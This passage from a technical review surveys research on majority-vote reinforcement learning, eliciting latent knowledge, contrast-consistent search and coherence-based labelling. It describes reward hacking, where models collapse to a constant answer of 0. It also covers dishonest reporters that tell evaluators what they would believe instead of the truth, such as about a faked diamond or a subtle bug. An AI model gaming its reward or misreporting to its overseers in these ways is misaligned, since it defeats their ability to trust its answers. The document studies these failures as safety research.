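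Accuracy also rose on the AIME, even though the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions. 92% of the individual rewards still matched what an answer key would have given, which can happen when wrong answers are scattered. If three of sixteen answers agree on a wrong number, one is right, and the other twelve are all different wrong numbers, the vote correctly gives 0 to those twelve. That makes 75% of the rewards correct, but giving 0 to all sixteen answers would make 94% correct, so the 92% figure makes the method look better than it is. The update also makes the three wrong answers more likely, because the vote rewards them.

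### How voting sharpens the answers to one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does by applying the exact solution for a KL penalty. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its probability after one full round of training is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts with probability 0.60 rises to 0.80. If the trainer then makes the new model the reference and repeats the process twice, the probability rises to 0.92 and then 0.97. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so if the correct answer had the other 0.40, its probability falls to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

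If the reference were kept as the original model rather than reset, the majority answer would stay at 0.80 however long training lasted. But at the much smaller $\beta$ that developers often use, even a fixed reference barely constrains the model.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes it more likely. Real training is slower than the formula implies because it takes only a partial step per vote.

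When each question is considered separately, this sharpening can raise accuracy no higher than the share of questions on which the original majority answer was right. Suppose the majority answer has probability 0.60 on every question and is right on 70% of them, and on the other 30% the correct answer has the remaining 0.40. Accuracy then starts at 54% and rises to 70%.

Taking more samples doesn't remove this limit. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error in a vote into two parts, chance variation from the limited number of samples and bias in the majority itself. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 15 samples picks it about 79% of the time, and a vote over 63 samples about 95%. If the model gives the right answer only 40%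 of the time, the votes pick the wrong answer at those same rates. Wang and colleagues note that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident outputs. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct for only three problems. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it had started with, whether or not that answer was correct.

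### Collapse to a constant answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with correct labels as the source of reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On each of two sets of mathematics training problems, the two methods led to about the same peak accuracy on separate competition tests, roughly double the original model's. When the model was trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, voting matched correct labels at first, then peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance with correct labels. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward from voting jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

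Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer is an optimal policy for this reward, because all of the model's answers then agree. Learning to do so may be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

A case from April 2026 shows that a model can still work out correct solutions after its final answers collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting as the reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other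 samples also gave 0.

Once a model reaches this state, it is very unlikely to leave it under GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward.

Tuning can delay collapse but has not reliably prevented it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Related rewards failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy (high certainty about each next token) led to repetitive text.

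The results depend heavily on the starting model. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical training, improved under majority voting without later collapsing. Llama 3.2 3B began to benefit after they fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, and benefited more if they first trained it on additional mathematical text. Fine-tuning it on final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

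### Why collapse spreads across questions

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) traces two effects to the parameters that questions share. The first is that the model's answers all become 0. The second is that He and colleagues found training stable on 128 or fewer problems, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Sharpening each question separately would make the model more certain of many different answers, and it wouldn't explain either effect.

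In Ding's simplest model, every question has two possible answers, A and B, and each vote uses three samples. If the model answers A with probability $p$, voting changes the log-odds of A on average in proportion to

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when A is the more likely answer and negative when B is. Each question has its own parameter, and a shared parameter shifts all the questions towards A or B. In a language model, the shared parameter could be a general preference for a certain number or format.

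Suppose a model answers A with probability 62% on half the questions and B with probability 62% on the other half, so the two halves' pulls on the shared parameter cancel. A small random shift then makes A slightly more likely on every question. The model now answers A with probability 65% on the first half and B with probability only 60% on the second. The pull towards A is 0.067 and the pull towards B is 0.047, so the shared parameter moves further towards A and the imbalance grows.

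If the questions had started at 90%, the same shift would have produced a pull of 0.068 towards A and 0.076 towards B, and the stronger pull towards B would have corrected the shift. The shift switches from growing to being corrected at about 79%. Training therefore makes the shared shift less dangerous as it makes the model more certain about each question.

The number of questions determines whether this happens in time. With $N$ questions, each question's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives a contribution from every question. With more questions, the model takes longer to become certain about each one, and the shared shift has longer to grow. Ding estimates the critical number as

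$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F_0\big)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance shift, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each question, $F_0$ is the initial pull of each question and $F^*$ is the largest possible pull, about 0.096. In simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the critical number is about 510 questions when the model starts at 62% on each, and about 4,500 when it starts at 73%. Doubling $\lambda$ divides both numbers by four.

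Ding also trained a small Transformer, in which removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's yes-or-no predictions for individual runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time. Rewarding a more even mix of answers across each batch didn't solve the problem, because the instability moved to another shared direction.

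Zuo and colleagues used benchmarks of at most 500 questions, which may help explain why their training was mostly stable. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. They suggest that a model quickly settles on one answer to each question in such a small set, after which the votes are unanimous and training has little further effect.

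### How wrong votes can still give useful updates

Because questions share the model's parameters, improvements on one can also spread to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that training on majority votes sometimes raises accuracy above that of the original model's majority answers, which sharpening each question separately cannot do. In their experiments, questions with a wrong majority later gained a correct majority about three times as often as resampling alone would produce.

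They attribute this to the combined effect of the batch. Each update adds together the changes from many questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of them.

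Wrong votes therefore matter mainly if they push the weights in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues compare the update from voting with the one from correct labels and measure the part that points sideways. Let $R$ be the size of this sideways part relative to the correct update. If the error from a wrong vote is typically as large as a question's correct contribution, then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g},$$

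where $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share with wrong votes. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors from different questions point the same way, and $\rho_g$ does the same for the correct contributions.

A bigger batch averages out unrelated errors but leaves most of the shared ones. For example, when half the votes are wrong, $\rho_g$ is 0.02 and the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), the sideways part of the update is 29% as large as the correct update with 256 questions and 10% as large with 2,560. If the errors are instead as aligned as the correct contributions ($\rho_e = 0.02$), the figures are 54% and 50%.

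On Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct contributions had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right, and the voting errors had an alignment of about 0.0004. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from voting pointed in the same direction as the one from correct labels, within the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately flipped 30% of the rewards, which left the direction intact when they chose the rewards at random but destroyed it when they used a rule that selected the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers.

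These results hold only if the batch is large and errors on different questions are unrelated, a condition that widespread misconceptions would violate. Training repeatedly on the same questions may also let their errors build up. The measurements exclude questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, where a vote can only reward a mistake. The agreement in direction applies to one update at a time, and over a whole run, training on correct labels still gave a more accurate majority on new questions.

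The two October 2026 accounts are compatible. A push towards answering 0 everywhere is a shared error that a large batch doesn't average out. It could be too small to measure early in training and still grow until it dominates.

### What the remedies prevent

The most direct remedy is to set the pseudo-labels before training and leave them unchanged. Shafayat and colleagues had the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on every problem, then trained on those labels. Accuracy was about the same as with continually updated votes, and training was much more stable. If the model starts answering 0 to everything, it earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 0. However, wrong labels stay wrong, even if the model later becomes able to correct them.

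They also tried training only on the third of the DAPO problems where the original model's votes were most decisive. This delayed collapse for at least three passes through the data, as Ding's theory would predict for questions the model is already confident about. Alternatively, a developer can stop training when accuracy starts to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of DAPO for this was enough to find a good stopping point.

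Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to make the vote more independent of the answers it rewards. In one version, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. This discourages answers that depend on the wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything still earns the full reward. Training with this method was stable on one dataset but collapsed on another, DAPO.

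In a second version, the votes come from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model. After each step, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's. If that fraction is 0.1%, the teacher takes about 690 steps to close half the gap to a student that has stopped changing. A student that suddenly shifts towards 0 therefore earns little reward at first. The method didn't collapse in the experiments, but the teacher could eventually make the same shift because it follows the student.

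*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rounds of voting and aims to reject wrong answers that are common in the first round but not in the second. The model first answers as usual. The trainer then makes a temporary copy of the model, lowers the probability of its most confident outputs and samples answers from the copy. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two rounds. Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% in the first round and 10% in the second, while the right one gets 30% in both. The harmonic means are 17% and 30%, so the right answer wins. A wrong answer that remains common in both rounds would still win.

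The table compares these methods on Qwen3-4B-Base after training on a version of DAPO with about 14,000 problems. The "original" figures come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues and the "repeat" figures from Du and colleagues.

| Reward | MATH-500, original | GSM8K, original | MATH-500, repeat | GSM8K, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 47.4% | 87.0% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
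| Vote across rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 91.6% |
| Vote by slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 74.5% | 91.7% |
| Two-stage vote | – | – | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Correct labels | 83.6% | 85.1% | 76.8% | 91.8% |

On GSM8K, the slow teacher beat plain voting by 28 points in the original tests but by only 0.4 in the repeat. The untrained model's scores also differ so much between the two that the teams must have prompted or marked it differently. Some of the large gains in the original tests may therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form. The case for these remedies rests more on their stability than on higher accuracy.

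Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their method, CoVo, checks whether the reasoning leads to the final answer. It samples several solutions to a problem and collects their final answers. At each step of a solution, it checks which of these answers the model assigns the highest probability, given the reasoning so far. The reward is higher if this is usually the solution's own answer, and if any steps that favor another answer come early. Solutions with the same final answer share a combined reward, and CoVo adds a bonus for exploring less likely reasoning.

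Suppose some solutions to the sucrose question answer 68.4 grams and others follow the same reasoning but answer 0. By the last step, the reasoning should make 68.4 much more likely than 0, so the solutions that answer 0 should earn less. This could keep answering 0 from becoming a habit. But if every sample already answers 0, the check can't detect the problem because it has no other answer to compare. With CoVo, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% that GRPO achieved with correct labels.

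Other methods are more selective about when to trust a vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes one that rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and also marks some unlikely answers as wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods in this area still depend on how often the model generates an answer. A mistake the model makes consistently can therefore still be rewarded under any of these methods.

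### Combining agreement with an outside check

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. Some answers can be checked independently even if no person knows the solution. For example, in a puzzle that asks for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, a program can easily check a proposed solution even when finding one is hard. In preliminary experiments, He and colleagues found that rewards based on checking solutions gave sustained improvement without the collapse they saw with voting.

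When agreement is the only reward, a model earns the maximum by giving the same answer to every question. When a developer also rewards correctness, this strategy earns less than the maximum because the answer is nearly always wrong, but it can still earn more than trying to solve the questions if agreement is weighted too heavily. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and agreement earns up to $w$ more, in proportion to the share of the model's samples that match the majority. If 0 is the right answer to 1% of the questions, always answering 0 earns $0.01+w$ on average. A model that solves 80% of the questions and agrees with its majority 80% of the time earns $0.8+0.8w$. At $w=0.5$, solving the problems earns 1.20 and always answering 0 earns 0.51, but always answering 0 earns more once $w$ exceeds 3.95.

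On harder questions, where accuracy and agreement are both 20%, honest attempts get an average reward of only 0.30 at the same weight, so always answering 0 gets a higher reward. The weight would have to be below about 0.24 to prevent this. A safer design gives the agreement bonus only to correct answers. With $w=0.5$, always answering 0 then gets 0.015 on average, while honest attempts on the hard questions get about 0.22 if all correct answers to a question count as agreeing with each other.

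## Whether consistency can pick out true answers

Some questions have no outside check. For example, a model might search a long program for subtle sabotage when no person could tell whether its verdict is right. Developers can still require the model's answers to be consistent with each other, but this helps only if true answers are more consistent than the false ones the model might give instead.

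### Reporting the facts or what a judge would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault and considers complicated sequences of actions for stopping thieves. Its predictor works out what each sequence would do and forecasts what the camera would show. People watch the forecast and approve the actions if it shows the diamond still there at the end, so they would also approve a plan that replaced the diamond with a convincing fake.

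The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its internal state, because the swap affects the video it forecasts. This information is called *latent knowledge* because it is hidden from the people watching. The developer therefore trains a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for simple scenarios, so the developer trains the reporter on those.

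Two kinds of reporter do equally well on such scenarios. A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

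This is the copying problem from the arithmetic example, with the judge in place of the student. In that example, someone knew the right answers, so the developer could distinguish copying from correct answering by adding students who were wrong. Christiano and colleagues look for similar data here. They consider having a person tamper with the camera and then label the result, or giving the labellers AI assistants. For each proposal, they can describe a bad reporter that simulates the best-informed person available, who may still miss something the predictor represents.

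They look for the worst case, rejecting a proposal as soon as someone describes a plausible situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the bad reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show that a proposal isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

### Penalties that might favour the honest reporter

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues try penalising how the human simulator arrives at them. They first consider penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Suppose the human model takes 1,000 units to describe, and the translation takes 10 units for each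 layer of abstraction between the two sets of concepts. The penalty then favours the translator by 500 units if there are 50 layers, but favours the human simulator by 500 units if there are 150.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what happens, while the human simulator has to work it out again from the video. The penalty fails if imitating human reasoning on the training questions takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

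They also consider penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator seems to need the forecast video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft takes place. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could learn to answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

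The developer can check consistency by comparing answers across scenarios. Suppose the actions and videos in two scenarios are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports tampering only where it is obvious, and this difference looks suspicious. To avoid such inconsistencies, it would have to consider many other scenarios before answering, without knowing which ones the developer will compare. Honest answers might then require the least computation.

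A reporter can pass a consistency check without giving true answers by playing what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It chooses answers that look consistent as a set, rather than imitating a person's answer to each question separately. A consistency check therefore helps if choosing such answers takes more computation than translating the model's knowledge into answers, but nobody has proved that it does.

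The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator bases its answers only on the video and the actions, so they should vary less than a translator's. But a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. This makes its answers more varied without making them honest.

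### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a practical method that looks for truth in a model's activations by using the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For each claim, the researcher writes one prompt that affirms it and one that denies it, for instance by ending the same question with "Yes" or "No". They record the model's activations on both, then subtract the average activation within the affirming group and within the denying group to reduce the effect of the final word. They then train a *probe*, a linear function that converts activations into a probability.

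Let $q$ be the probe's output for the claim and $q'$ its output for the negation. The loss, as Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, write it, is

$$L=(q+q'-1)^2+\min(q,q')^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards a decisive answer. The table shows why both are necessary.

| Claim $q$ | Negation $q'$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
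|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second term excludes a probe that always outputs 0.5, which satisfies the first term perfectly but is uninformative. But the last two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that labels every claim correctly from one that labels every claim wrongly. Researchers usually report whichever direction is more accurate, which requires an answer key. In practice, a few labelled claims are enough. If one direction is right 80% of the time, the majority among 15 labelled claims will identify it about 99.6% of the time.

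In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues raised the more serious objection that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not just truth. For example, it can output 1 for a claim and 0 for its negation when a character in the prompt agrees with the claim, and the reverse when the character disagrees. With 1,000 claims there are $2^{1000}$ labellings with zero loss, and only one is correct. A linear probe can't produce most of these, but it can produce the ones that correspond to prominent features of the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS sometimes picked up the character's opinion instead of the truth.

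### What logic alone can exclude

One response is to check more claims against each other. Hess and Levine measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is by its distance from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. If a model gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 0.75 and 0.25.

Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that this correction, moving to the nearest coherent forecast with distance measured to match the scoring rule, improves the score whatever happens. The total Brier penalty falls from 0.17 to 0.125 if the claim is true, and from 1.17 to 1.125 if it is false. The improvement is 0.045 either way, so it provides no evidence about whether the claim is true.

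Adding logically related claims has the same limit. Take two unrelated claims, A and B, together with "A and B" and "A or B". There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, and four of them are consistent, one for each combination of truth values for A and B. Every possible state of the world has a consistent description, so logical checks alone can't identify the true one.

### Internal coherence maximisation

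Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use what a pretrained model has already learned. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), looks for a set of labels that predict one another. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\,|\,x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I(D),$$

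where $P$ is the model's probability, $I(D)$ counts the logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

If exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true, four of the 16 labellings remain. Two are mixed, such as labelling both honesty and hacking the tests as acceptable, and the model predicts the labels in these poorly from one another. The other two are the sensible labelling and its reverse. The model assigns a higher probability to the sensible one because it has learned what "harmless" means. CCS has no comparable way to choose between a labelling and its reverse.

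Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels and then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If the score changes by $\Delta\le 0$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

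The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly, to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. The search therefore accepts a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting such drops early helps it escape poor labellings.

The repair step matters because a set that gives every example the same label is highly predictable, like the constant answer that majority voting can produce. Suppose the model predicts each label in a sensible set of 100 with probability 0.8, and each label in an all-"true" set with probability 0.98. The sums of logarithms are −22.3 and −2.0. With $\alpha=50$, Wen and colleagues' starting value, the all-"true" set scores about 1,015 points higher before contradictions are subtracted, and 50 contradictory pairs would subtract only 100 points even if each counted twice. They report that maximising the score alone left many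 contradictions, which is why ICM repairs them directly. Without the logical checks, the search almost always gave every example the same label on the Alpaca dataset, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

### How well the labels worked

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM found. The tasks were to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct (GSM8K), whether answers about common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts had a male author. The CCS figures are for the best layer of the network and the better of the two directions.

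| Task | CCS | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are correct answers, except for Alpaca, where they are individual people's judgements. On the other three tasks, ICM came within about a percentage point of the correct answers. The gender task is closest to the intended use because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so human labels would have limited the model.

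The method also worked with reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues used a scaled-up version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on high-quality human labels. Another of Anthropic's reward models gave the two assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where there is usually a definite right answer.

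Wen and colleagues designed a task to defeat ICM. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the general idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. ICM finds a concept that comes naturally to the model, which may not be the one the developer wants. Qiu and colleagues' description-length theory implies a similar dependence on the pretrained model.

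The main worry for questions beyond human ability is that ICM could find the human simulator's answers instead of the true ones. A model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people believe, so labels that follow human opinion, including its mistakes, could be as coherent and as easy to predict as true labels.

### Tests with misleading features

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested related methods on less convenient data. They tested bootstrapped prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels as a guide, but not ICM itself. Bootstrapped prompting takes less compute than ICM, and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate. They also tested CCS and probes trained on easy questions with known answers. The models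 were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, answering without written reasoning.

The first test added distracting features to mathematics problems. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. Accuracy seemed to fall further when the feature was more prominent to the model.

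In a second dataset, each political statement had a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning. Every method gave labels that mostly followed leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all still did when it was about correctness. This is strong evidence for Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because leaning is an ordinary feature of real statements and the problem affects many methods besides CCS.

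The problems caused by unbalanced data were less regular. Many safety tasks involve rare failures, so the researchers trained probes on sets of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether the probes could rank safe commands above malicious ones. Only one method achieved an AUROC above 0.75, a probe trained solely on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. On mathematics, CCS did worse when all the training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, no worse when they were all wrong.

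The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions and checked whether the scores were more extreme for the mathematics, as they should be. For every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the total variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both. For CCS, part of the reason may be its loss, which penalises a probability of 0.5 to exclude uninformative probes. This works against calibration when 0.5 is the right probability.

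Combining CCS with labelled easy questions or combining many probes sometimes helped, but neither reliably solved any of these problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because the methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to test them against.

### A limit on learning honesty from feedback

The vault example suggests that good feedback might not be enough to produce an honest model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a set of variables that influence one another, and a model's beliefs as its own version of that description. An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the model's beliefs, and *truthful* if it is correct. If a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time, the referee's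 decision is honest but not truthful when the linesman is wrong.

For a capable enough model with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding correct answers would be a reasonable way to train honesty if correctness could be checked directly. But the reward comes from an *evaluator*, which may be a person or an automatic process, and the evaluator can only compare the model's answer with its own best guess.

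Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. If the evaluator always overlooks one type of bug, a model gets more reward for saying that programs with that bug are correct. Every model that maximises the reward is then dishonest about those programs. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the model can't learn to anticipate them.

Their main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Compare two goals:

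$$U=1\ \text{if the answer is the most probable truth},\qquad \tilde U=1\ \text{if the answer matches the evaluator's}.$$

In each case the score is otherwise 0. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers are best under both goals there, and a model that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere earns full reward. On a program with a bug too subtle for the evaluator, this model answers as the evaluator would, although its own beliefs imply that the program is faulty. A training method that doesn't distinguish between models that perform optimally in training may produce this one, so it can't guarantee an honest model even when all its feedback is correct.

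Most of the assumptions make the developer's task easier. The model and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so the developer doesn't have to translate between their concepts. The model is never mistaken about what it observes, and each question is about the value of one variable. The most important assumption is indifference, which means that training may return any model with optimal behaviour. If one of those models is dishonest, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will return a dishonest model.

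Real training has an inductive bias, so it is never completely indifferent. This leaves room for methods that deliberately favour honest models among equally capable ones, as Christiano and colleagues hoped their penalties would, and for methods that use a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they suggest basing feedback on interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. CCS also uses internals, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, although Farquhar and colleagues' objection still applies.

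The theorem still applies if training adds a consistency penalty that depends only on the answers to the training questions. The honest model and the model that imitates the evaluator give the same answers to those questions, so they get the same consistency score. Applying the penalty to additional, unlabelled questions could distinguish the two models, but only if some of those questions would mislead the evaluator and the imitator's resulting errors contradict each other or its other answers.

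### Whether small checks add up

In practice, developers can compare only a few answers at a time. ICM's logical checks compare claims in pairs, an approach that works when each question has an obvious counterpart, such as the same comparison in reverse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open question whether consistency on every fixed-size subset of problems is enough, in practice, to ensure consistency overall.

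Checking a model's judgements a few at a time can miss an inconsistency in the full set. Suppose a model judges that reply A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any two of these judgements are compatible, but all three together are not. The same can happen with ten replies, each judged better than the next and the last judged better than the first. Any nine of the ten judgements are compatible, so a check on nine at a time would find nothing wrong.

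Having the model compare every pair among the ten replies can solve this problem, because checking all 120 groups of three is then enough to rule out every ring. Suppose the shortest ring, in which each reply is judged better than the next, has more than three replies. Its first and third replies have also been compared. If the third was judged better, the first three replies form a ring of their own. If the first was judged better, leaving out the second gives a shorter ring. Both cases produce a ring shorter than the shortest one, so the shortest ring can't have more than three replies.

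Most subjects are less orderly than a ranking. A claim about an experiment may conflict with a combination of results, definitions and calculations that nobody thought to group together. Random checks are unlikely to find the contradiction, because 1,000 judgements form about 166 million groups of three, and only one of those groups may contain it. Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability enforces some of these more complicated relationships without anyone writing them down. AISI points out that, in general, the model would have to discover which questions are relevant to a given answer, and suggests that active learning, in which a system chooses its own questions, or adversarial games might help.

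## Penalties on distance from the starting model and on steep gradients

Consistency and calibration checks examine particular answers, so someone has to choose what to compare. Developers can also constrain training without examining the content of answers. They can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, or steer it away from solutions where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. These constraints do not require paired prompts or an answer key, but they cannot directly distinguish calculating an answer from copying it.

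### What a KL penalty achieves against a flawed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward hacking grows as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score counted as the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then trained GPT-3 models to score well with the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score roughly followed

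$$R=d\,(c_1-c_2\ln d),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the reward model. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and is back where it started at 55. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in training without a separate reward model.

Adding a KL penalty left the gold score at any given distance from the starting model about the same. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on this curve, as ending the run sooner would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

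### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

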